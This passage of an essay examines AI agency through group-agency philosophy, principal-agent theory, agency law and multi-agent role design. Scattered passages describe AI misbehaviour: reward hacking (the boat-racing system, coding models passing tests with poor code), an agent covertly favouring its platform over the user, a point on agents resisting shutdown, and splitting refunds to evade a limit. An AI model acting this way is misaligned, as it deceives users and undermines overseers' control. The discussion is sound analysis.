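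The board can resolve this in two ways. It can vote on *p* and *q* and accept whatever follows, but then it launches a product that two of its three directors would not launch. Or it can vote only on the launch and decline, but then it cannot give a reason, since each reason for launching has majority support. Pettit argues that a group with declared purposes is bound to run into such conflicts and has to apply the discipline of reason to its judgements as a group. For example, a board that recorded in March that the product was safe, and in April that it would sell, cannot easily tell its investors in May that it has decided not to launch it.

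With more questions to vote on, a board can reach a conclusion that all its directors reject. Suppose a launch requires three things, and director A accepts only the first and second, B only the first and third, and C only the second and third. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so a board that reasons from its votes will launch, although no director thinks it should. List cites formal results behind such cases. The members' judgements may still determine the group's judgements, but not one question at a time, so counting the directors who favour launching is not enough to find out the board's view.

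The dilemma removes one objection to group agency, which is that a group's judgements are just its members' judgements counted up. It does not make the board an agent, because a spreadsheet that tallied the votes would produce the same pattern without pursuing any goal.

The arithmetic is the same if the three voters are language models, so an engineer who builds a panel of AI agents has to decide whether they vote on the reasons or on the result. The arithmetic does not help explain how an AI system relates to the people who made it. List admits that he has no comparable theorem for that relation, but says he does not need one. Directors make up a board, whereas designers only cause an AI system to exist and to have certain tendencies, as parents do with a child. A multi-agent system involves both relations, since its component agents make it up and its designers cause it to exist without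 being part of it.

### Telling a group agent from a crowd

A group can achieve a shared goal without being an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes strangers on a beach who reach a drowning child by forming a human chain. But nothing about how the group is organised determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what those particular people would have thought of.

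The beach group lacks purposive flexibility, the ability to keep pursuing a goal as circumstances change. A sunflower follows the sun, but it copes with too little variation to be called an agent. A company or a church has procedures for making new plans, and these procedures still work when the staff change.

Pettit also requires acquiescence, meaning that members knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs. Members need not be willing. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still knows that her work contributes to what the company does. The group also needs a voice, either that of an authorised spokesperson or one that the members construct together, so that it can make commitments, and it must be able to honour them.

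Ant colonies and beehives pursue goals flexibly without any of this. Pettit calls them organic agents because each insect plays its part more or less mechanically, as a cell does in a body. He assumes that people cannot form a group agent in that way, because they regard what they do for a group as their own action, which others could ask them to answer for.

The table applies these tests to three kinds of AI system.

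| Test | One model, called once | One model with memory and tools | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal as conditions change | Barely, since it gives one reply and stops | Yes, within the range of its tools | Yes, if it can replan when a part fails |
| Members knowingly take part | Has no members | Has no members | Doubtful, and varies with what each agent receives |
| Has a single voice | Yes, for one reply | Yes, while its record is intact | Only if the design provides one |
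| Keeps its commitments | No, beyond that reply | Only if it stores and consults them | Only if the parts share a record of them |

An engineer can test a system's flexibility by making the kind of changes that Pettit imagines for the beach group. She can remove the tool that a coding system normally uses to run its tests, or replace the coding model with a different one halfway through a task. If the system finds another way to reach the same goal, it has something like a company's ability to make new plans. If it stops, or if the new model starts on a different goal, the earlier success probably depended on one fixed routine or one component.

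Acquiescence is harder to judge. A Claude Code teammate that has read the task list can state what its work is for, while a translation agent may receive one sentence and no context. It is unsettled whether the teammate *knows* this in Pettit's sense. If it does not, the system might still be an agent of the organic kind, closer to a hive than to a company. There would then be reason to be careful with predictions that depend on members understanding the system's purpose, such as the prediction that one of them will notice when an instruction defeats that purpose.

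In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit argues that in practice only dealings between persons, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. For example, people make contracts with a firm and hold it to them. This test is sensible for human groups, because an unorganised crowd can hardly make a joint commitment, but it is less reliable for language models. A model can write "I will send the report on Friday" when the surrounding software cannot restart it on Friday. For AI systems, a kept commitment is therefore much better evidence than a promise. Even then, the commitment may belong to someone else, since a customer promised a refund by a shop's chatbot will expect the shop to pay.

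On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. Townsend (2013) points out in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that it is hard to see how a collective could do this unless it were already an agent. A founder might solve this problem by writing the rules before the group exists. Multi-agent systems normally start this way, because an engineer connects the parts. But then one could object that the purposes are the engineer's rather than the system's.

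### Purposes of one's own

Dai gives the fullest version of this objection. She calls the conception of agency that List and Pettit share mechanistic, because it defines agency by what a system can do with the information it has. She contrasts it with a volitional conception that draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. On Taylor's view, agents not only compare outcomes but also judge their own motives by the kind of person they want to be, which he calls strong evaluation. For example, a shop assistant who returns a dropped wallet because she doesn't want to be a thief is evaluating strongly, whereas she would only be comparing outcomes if she returned it because there was a camera.

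Taylor also required original purpose. He argued that a computer calculating a payroll has only a derivative purpose, because if another user ran the same program to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Dai considers whether newer training methods give a model original purpose. In Constitutional AI, a model helps to judge and improve its own answers according to written principles, which looks a little like strong evaluation. But people wrote the principles, so she concludes that the purpose is still derivative.

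Taylor's example combines two ideas, of which only the second is still largely true of current systems. The first is that the user's description alone settles what the machine is doing. This is not true of an AI agent, which will open different files and run different calculations depending on whether its goal is to calculate the payroll or pi. An observer could tell which it was without asking the user. The second idea is that the goal came from outside the machine. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that people specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, which are free mainly in choosing intermediate goals and plans.

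An outside origin does not clearly disqualify a goal. People acquire many of their aims from parents, schools and employers. A company gets its purposes from its founders, so if an outside origin made purposes merely derivative, companies would fail the test along with AI systems. A follower of Taylor can reply that a company, unlike an AI system, consists of people who have original purposes. This is a serious reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the company is an agent in its own right.

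Dai concedes that nobody can verify from outside whether a system is engaging in strong evaluation. This makes the concept of little use for predicting whether an agent will delete a database, though it could still matter for deciding whom to praise or blame. She advises asking whether a system does a particular job well, such as giving talk therapy, for which standards exist, rather than whether it is a good person. She also suggests treating the system as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build, and asking who took part and whether the process was legitimate.

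### Agency as a relation

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status that emerges from social interaction and is inseparable from accountability. They reject the assumption, shared by the mechanistic and volitional conceptions, that agency is located inside an individual person, company or machine. On this view, the same system can have agency in one setting and lack it in another, depending on the observer and the legal context.

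If a firm's purchasing software orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the engineer who reads the log may say that the software chose the quantity. To the furniture seller, the firm ordered the chairs. The firm's finance director might blame the employee who switched the software on. On a relational view, each of them is deciding, for some practical purpose, who will count as having acted, rather than making a better or worse guess at one hidden fact.

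Timaite and Castelle think technology companies have a motive to present their products as agents, because the label can shift blame onto the model. This motive is plausible, but the experiments on wording only weakly support the idea that the label shifts blame on its own. Timaite and Castelle also think their view supports a form of "social licensing" for models that companies present as agents.

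The relational view is better at explaining who counts as having acted than what the software can do. If the seller rejects the order, the software will either try another seller or stop, regardless of who is watching or what the law calls it. Anyone predicting the next order needs to know about that capacity, whatever it is called. List's conditions are useful for that purpose, but they do not determine who should pay for the chairs.

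### Agency by degrees

Both List and Dai define conditions that a system either meets or fails. In their University of Michigan working paper, updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton instead treat agency as a matter of degree. They describe it by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (estimating the value of the available actions), decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning from feedback, and autonomy (exercising the other six without outside control). Each capacity can be stronger or weaker, so an agent is a point in a seven-dimensional space.

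Something with only limited capacities to act can still be an agent. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up is much like the larva. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, provided that people keep its limits in mind. They also accept that an organised group made up of agents can itself be an agent.

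In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions and examines one case in detail, a video recommender that learns to maximise the time people spend watching.

| Dimension | What it means | Crook's rating of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably brings about certain outcomes in varied conditions | High |
| Structural coherence | Its parts work together | High |
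| Learning | Experience changes its behaviour | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Its behaviour suits the context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starts actions unprompted | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinates earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflects on its goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Has a body in an environment | Very low |

An AI agent that writes code would have a different profile. Its record of earlier steps gives it more temporal coherence, and it can extend its abilities by writing new programs. It may learn less, because using a model does not normally change its weights, although stored notes can partly compensate. A multi-agent system could easily score below the recommender on structural coherence. Crook rates the recommender highly there because developers often train all parts of such a network together towards one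 objective. Developers who build a multi-agent system from ready-made language models usually have not trained them to work together.

Profiles also explain how people misjudge machines. According to Crook, people recognise an agent mainly by whether it has a body, moves on its own, pursues goals and persists over time. The features that make an agent hard to deal with include learning, flexibility and coherence, which are not outwardly visible. A recommender has these hidden features and few of the visible ones, so people may spend an evening with a system that works against their longer-term aims without noticing that it is pursuing anything. An AI "employee" with a first name could instead look more like an agent than its capacities justify.

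The graded approach has limits. Crook says that the values in his comparison of a recommender, a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot are rough estimates. His list and the Michigan list overlap, but only his includes embodiment, and only the Michigan list includes expectation. A profile also does not determine where a legislature should draw the line between agents and non-agents. Predicting a system's behaviour does not require such a line, and it is more useful to know that the system plans well and remembers badly than to know that it is an agent.

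### The people inside a company

The strongest objection to comparing companies with AI systems is that a company acts through people who already understand norms. Its purchasing staff knew what a bribe was before they joined. If a supplier offers one in a form that no company rule mentions, they can still recognise it and refuse. So when a company changes its conduct in response to critics' reasons, the understanding may all have come from its staff.

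Pettit uses "conversable" to mean able to take part in an exchange of reasons. In his notes, List discusses the objection that a company is conversable only because its members are. He replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, however it does so. More than one mechanism could produce conversability, as with agency, and an AI system would need a different one from a company. List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system had such a mechanism.

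The reply shows that a conversable machine is possible in principle, but not that any existing system has a mechanism that performs the function of the buyer's understanding. The objection does not affect List's three conditions, because a robot that sets bottles upright meets them without understanding any norm. It does undermine the expectation that an AI system will behave as a decent company would in a situation that nobody planned for.

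The question has become harder to settle by talking to the system, because language models learned from people's writing and can usually explain what is wrong with a bribe. But Dai points out that a system can produce the sentence "action A is better than action B" without doing A. A better test would look at what an agent does. Suppose a purchasing agent is about to place an order when it receives a message that the supplier uses forced labour. In other runs, it receives a message in the same tone that the supplier has changed its logo. An agent that responds to reasons should change its order in the first case and not in the second, even when its instructions mention neither. If it changes the order both times, it is probably responding to the message's wording. If it condemns forced labour but places the order anyway, its stated reasons do not govern its actions.

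Having no human members also makes an AI system more independent than a company in one respect. List observes that a group agent can act only if some of its members do, while an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. A company that plans something illegal needs employees to carry it out, and any of them may refuse or report it. In a multi-agent system, a refusal has to come from a model's training or a built-in check.

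## Agency as acting on behalf of someone else

An employee can refuse to take part in a company's plans because she has interests of her own. Such interests are also the main difficulty when an agent acts on behalf of a principal. For example, an estate agent on a small commission may prefer a quick sale when the owner of the house wants the best price. Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, deals with how a principal can arrange pay and supervision so that the agent does what the principal wants. The law of agency covers the duties the two have to each other and when the principal must honour the agent's dealings with outsiders. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies both to AI and finds that they are good for identifying the problems but that the usual remedies may not work.

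### Pay, effort and the option to leave

The theory starts from two things the principal does not know. Hidden information is a fact about the agent, such as skill, that the principal cannot discover before making the deal. Hidden action is what the agent does afterwards, when the principal can see only the result. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that hidden action causes trouble because the principal gets the rewards of the work while the agent supplies the effort, a conflict that economists call moral hazard. The contract has to tie payment to outcomes because the principal cannot observe actions.

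Suppose a firm hires a freelance programmer to fix a bug. A quick attempt works with probability 0.4. If she also tests it thoroughly, the probability rises to 0.8, but testing costs her 2 in time and trouble (in hundreds of dollars, say). The firm cannot see whether she tested, so it offers a bonus *b* if the fix works. If she cares only about her average gain, she will test when

0.8*b* − 2 ≥ 0.4*b*,

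which means that *b* has to be at least 5. This is the incentive constraint.

She also has to want the job at all. If the firm adds a fixed fee *a*, and her best alternative (her outside option) would bring her a gain of *u*, she accepts when

*a* + 0.8*b* − 2 ≥ *u*.

This is the participation constraint. With a bonus of 5 and no fee, she gains 2 on average. If another client offered her a gain of 3, the firm would have to add a fee of at least 1.

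Hidden action can prevent work that is worth doing. Suppose the programmer's outside option is 0 and a working fix is worth 8 to the firm. Testing adds 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average and costs her 2, so a firm that could watch her would pay for it. A firm that cannot watch her has to offer the bonus of 5, which costs it 4 on average. That is more than the 3.2 it gains, so it forgoes the testing. Hidden information makes the problem worse. If testing costs her 3, the bonus has to be 7.5, and the firm may not know which kind of programmer it has hired.

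### Putting an AI agent into the inequality

If an AI coding agent takes over the job, some of these terms keep their meaning and others lose it.

| Term | For the programmer | For an AI coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | Chance of success without and with testing | The same |
| Effort cost, 2 | Her time and trouble | Computing time, for which someone else pays |
| Bonus, *b* | Money she can spend | At most a promise in the prompt |
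| Outside option, *u* | Her best alternative job | None |

The probabilities are the part of the principal-agent model that carries over best to AI systems. Testing can make a fix more likely to work whether a freelancer or an AI agent does it. The firm can estimate the chance of success with and without testing by running the AI agent a hundred times each way, while a freelancer would not agree to repeat the job that often.

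An AI agent may stop before it has tested enough, perhaps because its training favoured short answers. This resembles a person avoiding effort, but a line in the instructions may be enough to correct it, whereas the programmer needed a bonus of 5.

Whether a promised bonus changes an agent's behaviour can be measured. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, can respond to it. An engineer could promise a coding agent different sums for a working fix and count the tests it runs each time. If the count never changes, the inequality does not describe the agent. If the count rises with the sum, the model may only be imitating people who write about large rewards, in which case there would be no reason to expect a threshold at 5.

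The participation constraint has no obvious counterpart for AI agents. An AI agent can refuse a task, but it does not leave for a better offer, so the firm does not have to outbid anyone to keep it.

The theory fits much better when the agent is a company. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), the customer is the principal and the model's provider is the agent. A provider that charges for a good model could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Because the provider has costs and revenue, the inequality applies to it almost unchanged. An affordable inspection that reveals which model the provider used removes this moral hazard completely.

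Researchers can also train an agent to respond to pay. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes an experiment on mathematics problems with two small versions of Llama, Meta's language model. The experimenters first trained the agent to choose whatever paid it best. A program acting as principal then tried 21 different shares of the proceeds over 3,000 rounds and settled close to the share that the theory recommends. Contracts can evidently steer an agent trained this way, but the experiment leaves open whether they can steer one without that training.

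In another experiment, by Kirshner and colleagues, language models played both principal and agent. According to the summary in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to ones that relied on trust, and more deliberation brought the models' behaviour closer to economists' predictions. The models were trained on a great deal of economics, and effort was a disadvantage only under the game's rules, so their behaviour may reflect the theory they learned in training.

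### Training in place of pay

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is the main source for applying the theory to AI. It also describes a limit of the comparison. People already have preferences when they start a job, and an employer has to work around them. The designer of an AI system sets its goal, so in principle the system's goal is the same as the designer's, and there are no conflicting preferences to work around.

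A designer and an AI system can still come into conflict, even if the system isn't motivated by money or status. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the system learns to score well. If the score doesn't fully match what the designer wants, the system can act against the designer's wishes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for more speculative systems that might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards.

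Training and bonuses change different parts of the inequality. Paying the programmer 5 doesn't change her dislike of testing, and she stops testing if the firm stops paying. Training a coding model by scoring it more highly whenever it tests its work changes its weights, so it may keep testing in later jobs when nobody is scoring it.

It is misleading to call training rewards wages, because a model usually has no reward left to earn once a firm is using it. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) compares training on human ratings to awarding a bonus for excellent project management. The comparison holds for the designer, who in both cases has to choose a measure that identifies good work. For the model, training is more like a course that gives a programmer the habit of testing code.

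Employers also shape people's habits, through professional training and company culture, so the difference is partly one of degree. The difference also depends on who the principal is. A developer can change a model's dispositions, but a firm that rents the finished model must accept most of them, like an employer hiring someone whom another company trained. In an online shopping task, Phelps and Ranson found signs that a model's earlier training could override the user's preference. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* also summarises this result.

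### Contracts with gaps

A complete contingent contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one for most jobs, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

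Their best example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not cover vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom add implied terms to her written contract, including one against breaking the client's property. She also knows that she might have to pay for the vase or lose her good reputation. Adding a rule about vases would not solve the general problem. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, breaking the vase may be right.

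This example applies differently now than it did in 2018, because language models can usually infer that a client wants the vase intact. But that inference has to guide a model's behaviour without the sanctions that help enforce the implied term among people.

A second lesson is that rewarding only the measurable part of a job can make the rest worse. Economists have argued that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test scores, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from things that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a developer who rewards a coding model for passing tests may get code that passes the tests but is otherwise poor. The lesson holds wherever optimising one measure can take something away from another aim, even if no wages are involved.

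### Applying the theory to firms and teams

Kaltenpoth and Müller turn the theory into a guide for organisations that adopt a language model. In their framework, LLM ATLAS, they treat the organisation as the principal and the model as the agent, and look for hidden information and hidden action at each stage from collecting data to running the finished system. Before choosing a model, the organisation does not know its flaws. It can look for signals, such as published test results and model cards (developers' descriptions of how they built their models), or do its own screening with prompts designed to make the model misbehave. After deployment, the organisation cannot be sure what the model will do, so it monitors the model, for instance by having a second model check the answers.

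The framework depends on the organisation knowing less than it should about the model, but does not really require the model to pursue interests of its own. Kaltenpoth and Müller explain hidden information with George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones and owners of good cars withdraw. In that market the seller knows the car's quality, and a language model is more like the car than the seller. Its developer writes the model card and may want a sale, so an organisation has reason to do its own screening. Kaltenpoth and Müller built the framework from existing literature reviews and present it as a first proof of concept. It is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet measured its benefits.

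Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, needs much stronger assumptions. His model has *n* identical agents that respond to pay and dislike risk. Each chooses an effort *e* at a cost of ½*ce*². The designer sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort, and pays each agent a fixed sum plus *b* times that measure. An agent's best choice is then *e* = *b*/*c*. If a unit of output sells for *q*, the designer should set

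*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²),

where *r* is the agents' dislike of risk and *G*(*n*)σ² is the variance of the noise, which grows faster than the team does. Noisier measurement calls for weaker incentives, because the designer has to compensate agents for unpredictable pay.

Ray's main result is that a designer who can also change the team's size should respond to noise largely by shrinking the team. If *G*(*n*) is proportional to *n*², for example, the best *b* stays at *q*/2 however noisy the measure is, while doubling the variance cuts the best team size by about 29%. The abstract presents constant incentives as a general result, but the proof shows that they stay constant only when *G* is a power of *n*. With other functions, incentives still weaken as noise increases, though by less than they would in a team of fixed size.

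These results depend on the agents being risk-averse. If *r* is zero, *b* equals *q* and there is no limit to the best team size. Ray also adds a supervising agent, which monitors the others because better measurement makes its own pay steadier. If *r* were zero, it would not monitor them at all. Ray suggests that an agent might be risk-averse because very low payoffs could exhaust its budget and make it power down. That could be true of software that earns and spends its own money, but the manager in Microsoft's Agent Framework receives no pay. Ray leaves testing the model on real systems to future research. Even in current systems, though, a measure of a team's total output gives less information about any one agent as the team grows.

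### Loyalty, obedience and third parties

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of US agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which two parties agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Kolt notes that only a person or a body with legal capacity, such as a company, can be an agent. Current AI agents therefore do not qualify, even when they act on a user's behalf.

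A human agent owes the principal loyalty. If the principal gives her $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and she finds them for $9,000, she may not keep the difference. She must also obey lawful instructions and stay within her authority. Instructions never cover everything, so her authority includes whatever she reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to send a document overnight for at most $100 can choose the courier, but if she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

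The law also protects third parties who deal with an agent. When an agent acts with authority and discloses whom she represents, her contract binds the principal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that principals could otherwise keep the profitable contracts and disown the bad ones, and nobody could rely on agents. A principal may even have to honour a deal that the agent had no permission to make, if the principal made her look authorised, for instance by giving her the title "vice-president". This reasoning depends on what the third party could reasonably believe, so it is just as relevant when software makes the deal. A firm that lets its purchasing program sign emails as "Head of Procurement" may be inviting suppliers to rely on the title.

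Principals can also owe damages for harm their agents cause. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability, where the principal is liable for harm the agent caused within the relationship, from negligent supervision, where the principal is itself at fault for failing to train or supervise the agent.

A human agent can normally appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency, but in a multi-agent system an AI agent can start others whenever its software allows it. Kolt asks whether these new agents should report only to the agent that created them or also to the human user, who may know very little about them.

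### Duties for software that cannot owe them

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the law disciplines human agents with penalties that software cannot suffer. They propose training AI agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent, two duties the law already places on human agents. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a disloyal agent can appear to be all three. Suppose a user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and never learns of the lower price.

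The proposal identifies a real gap, but the company that would have to train the agent to be loyal may be the one that profits from its disloyalty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, which Riedl and Desai cite, ranks a platform's instructions above a user's. Riedl and Desai hope that firms will adopt loyalty as good practice, partly because courts treat firms that take precautions more favourably. Even then, the agent would have only a trained tendency to be loyal, not a duty, so the user would still need someone to claim against when it acts disloyally.

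*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) puts the duty on the people and companies that design and use the AI. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and Ayres and Balkin worry that firms could escape them by using programs that have no intentions. They propose judging the conduct by an objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would do, or treating the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. They argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a company that uses AI to give advice in a position of trust would owe its clients the highest standard of care, as it would with human advisers.

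A court could apply these rules without deciding whether an AI system has aims of its own. But it would still have to divide the duty when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public. Ayres and Balkin say each company's duty depends on its part in producing the system, which is reasonable but will not settle a close case.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want to attribute an AI system's conduct to others without making the system a legal person, though they would let courts treat some of that conduct as intentional. *Law-Following AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that AI agents be designed to obey the law themselves. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes such agents as "legal actors" that would have duties but not personhood, and would refuse illegal orders from their principals. This would be a valuable safeguard because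 an agent that refused to commit fraud would prevent a loss that a lawsuit could only compensate. But if the safeguard failed, an agent with no assets could not compensate anyone, so the law would still have to make a person or firm pay.

### Which conclusions need wages or self-interest

Without wages or self-interest, the minimum bonus of 5, the participation constraint and Ray's trade-off between risk and incentives no longer apply. Fines and disgrace also fail as deterrents, at least for the AI agent itself. Kolt warns that trying to restore these remedies by building an agent that cares about its own money or freedom could backfire. An agent that wants money has a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off.

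Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem, since AI agents tend to fail through lack of competence, while human agents often fail through lack of motivation. A bonus would not help a customer-service agent that misstates a refund policy in an unfamiliar case. This contrast is useful but incomplete, because the boat that circled its targets was competent but had learned to pursue the wrong thing.

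Information asymmetry remains, though in a different form, because it requires only that the principal does not know what the agent can do or has done. A firm can record every command that a coding agent runs and see whether it tested its fix, so the action in the worked example is no longer hidden. But the firm must still review the record, and Kolt notes that people cannot keep up with agents that work at great speed and scale, and that some actions, such as business decisions, are hard to evaluate even with full information. Other AI agents can help monitor the volume, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

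Monitoring alone also accomplishes less when the agent is an AI system. An employee who knows that her manager reads the logs may work more carefully because she could lose her job. With an AI agent, someone has to use the logs to change the prompt, the permissions or the model, or the same mistake is likely to happen again.

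## Roles and the division of work

An AI agent's role consists mostly of its prompt and permissions, so an engineer who changes these after the agent makes a mistake is also changing its role. Among people, a role depends heavily on what others expect of the person who holds it.

### Roles among people

Several groups expect different things from the clerk at a shop's refunds desk. Customers expect her to listen, her supervisor expects her to ask for a receipt, and the warehouse staff expect her to label whatever comes back. Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn described how such expectations turn into behaviour in *The Social Psychology of Organizations* (1966). The people around her let her know what they want, she acts on her own understanding of it, and they respond. Her job description is only one of these messages, and she may learn more from a colleague's reaction.

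A shop assistant's role gives her rights, such as refunding up to £50 without asking anyone, and duties, such as checking the date of purchase. If she neglects her duties, she may face sanctions. Her supervisor can reprimand her, and colleagues whose work she makes harder may stop covering for her when she is late.

A clerk can enforce a rule while telling the customer that she finds it silly. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "role distance" for the ways in which people show that they are more than the part they are playing. There are also limits to what she will do. *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?* (Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig, 2014) describes employees as contributing within a "zone of indifference" in return for pay and other inducements. Within that zone, they follow orders without needing to care about the result. Moving to the till for an afternoon is probably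 inside the clerk's zone. Telling customers that they have no legal right to a refund when they do may well be outside it, and she can object, refuse or resign.

### Roles that a program can check

Researchers on multi-agent systems wanted to describe roles precisely enough for software to use. Abbas and colleagues explain that a role in this research defines the behaviour expected of an agent, and that one agent can hold several roles. A designer can assign roles in advance, or the agents can settle into them as the system runs. Jacques Ferber and colleagues hold as a principle that the description of an organisation specifies what agents should do but not how, so a designer can replace one agent with another that works differently inside.

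MOISE+, which Jomi Hübner, Jaime Sichman and Olivier Boissier published in 2002, is one of the best-known models of this kind. It has three parts. The structural part defines the roles and groups, and specifies how many agents may hold each role, which roles one agent may combine, and who has authority over whom. The functional part breaks a shared goal into smaller goals and bundles these into missions. The deontic part, named after the logic of duty, connects the other two by specifying which missions the holder of a role may or must take on.

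For the refunds desk, the structural part could require one supervisor and up to five clerks, and forbid any agent to be both. The functional part could divide the goal of settling a complaint into finding the order, deciding whether the shop owes the customer money, paying, and writing to the customer. Paying is one mission, *pay*, and the other three steps form a second mission, *reply*. The deontic part then needs two lines:

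obl(clerk, *reply*, any time)

per(clerk, *pay*, opening hours)

The first line obliges whoever holds the role of clerk to take on the *reply* mission whenever it arises. The second permits a clerk to make payments during opening hours but does not require her to. Neither line covers the customers' expectations or what happens to a clerk who ignores a complaint.

The two lines also differ in how well software can enforce them. A program that manages the organisation can refuse a clerk agent's request to make a payment at midnight. It cannot make the agent write a good reply, because the agent's own program determines what it writes. At most it can detect that no reply has gone out and then warn someone or give the task to another agent.

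Dignum and Dignum (2018), in *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, leave out more to fit the whole organisation into one formal system. Their formulas describe states of the world and the possible sequences of later states. For example, ◇*settled* means that the complaint will eventually be settled on every possible path into the future. A role can be responsible for bringing about such a state, but Dignum and Dignum deliberately reduce responsibility to initiative, meaning that it is up to the role to act on the task. They leave norms and violations to their other work. This simplification is reasonable for planning, but "responsible" means much more in its everyday sense.

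They also strictly separate roles from agents. Outside agents can join the organisation, fill a role and leave, and they need not share its objectives. Their example is the Dutch gas market, where a state monopolist once directed the traders, the shippers and the managers of local transport. When the government opened the market to competition, the monopolist's role disappeared and the hierarchy collapsed. The other parties then had to coordinate among themselves, which required new abilities. Similarly, if an engineer deletes the coordinating agent from a multi-agent system, its work still has to be done, and a structural description identifies which other roles depended on that agent.

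### What a role consists of in a language-model system

In a language-model system, an agent's role usually consists of its instructions, its tool permissions, the information it can see and the format of its output. The table lists these for an AI agent that takes over the refunds desk.

| Component | Example | What keeps the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Refund only faulty goods, and be polite | Only the model's tendency to follow instructions |
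| Tool permissions | Can pay up to £50 at a time, cannot change prices | The payment software rejects anything else |
| Visible information | Receives the order record without the card number | The surrounding software leaves the number out |
| Output format | Returns an amount and a reason code | Software can reject a missing code, but not easily a false one |

The system enforces the £50 limit, but the agent is only asked to follow the rule about faulty goods. The payment software would not stop the agent from refunding £40 for a coat that the customer just dislikes. An engineer could enforce this rule too, by making the payment tool wait for the warehouse to confirm a fault, but there is no comparable way to enforce politeness.

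Even the £50 limit has a gap. If a customer is owed £120, the agent might make three payments of £40, and the software would accept each of them. A human clerk would probably understand that the limit exists to bring large refunds to her supervisor's attention. A language model may understand this too, but then its judgement is keeping it to the role, rather than the permission. Restrictions on information can fail in a similar way, since an agent that can run commands may be able to open a file the software did not send it.

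Designers can control what each agent sees to enforce roles that instructions alone would not secure. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) argues that multi-agent systems, like human institutions, should get reliable results from their structure, partly by dividing information between their members. An agent told to ignore a colleague's reasoning may still be influenced by it. The software can prevent this by never sending the agent that reasoning.

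*From Skills to Talent* similarly criticises existing systems for treating roles as "descriptive prompts rather than executable contracts", and blames this for agents claiming abilities they do not have. Its own system, OneManCompany, packages an agent's role, prompts, skills, tools and working principles as a "Talent". Everything that passes between the agent and the platform must go through six fixed interfaces. One gives each agent a queue and prevents it from running two tasks at once, another assembles what the model will see, and a third runs checks before and after each task. An agent therefore cannot skip a check by ignoring its prompt, although its working principles are still text that the model may or may not follow.

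OneManCompany also has performance reviews, improvement plans and dismissal, which its designers describe as "real consequences". These let the company replace poor agents, but there is no evidence that the prospect of being replaced makes agents more careful. In the designers' test, the system succeeded on 84.67% of the tasks in a software-development benchmark, about 15 percentage points more than the best earlier system. The test measured the system as a whole, so it does not show how much the roles contributed.

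A language model can also refuse part of a role, but the same training shapes its refusals in every role. If one model fills all the roles in a system, an instruction that the refunds agent would wrongly accept is likely to get past the supervisor agent too. Even a justified refusal has an effect only if the software then stops or passes the matter to a person.

### Whether a title improves the work

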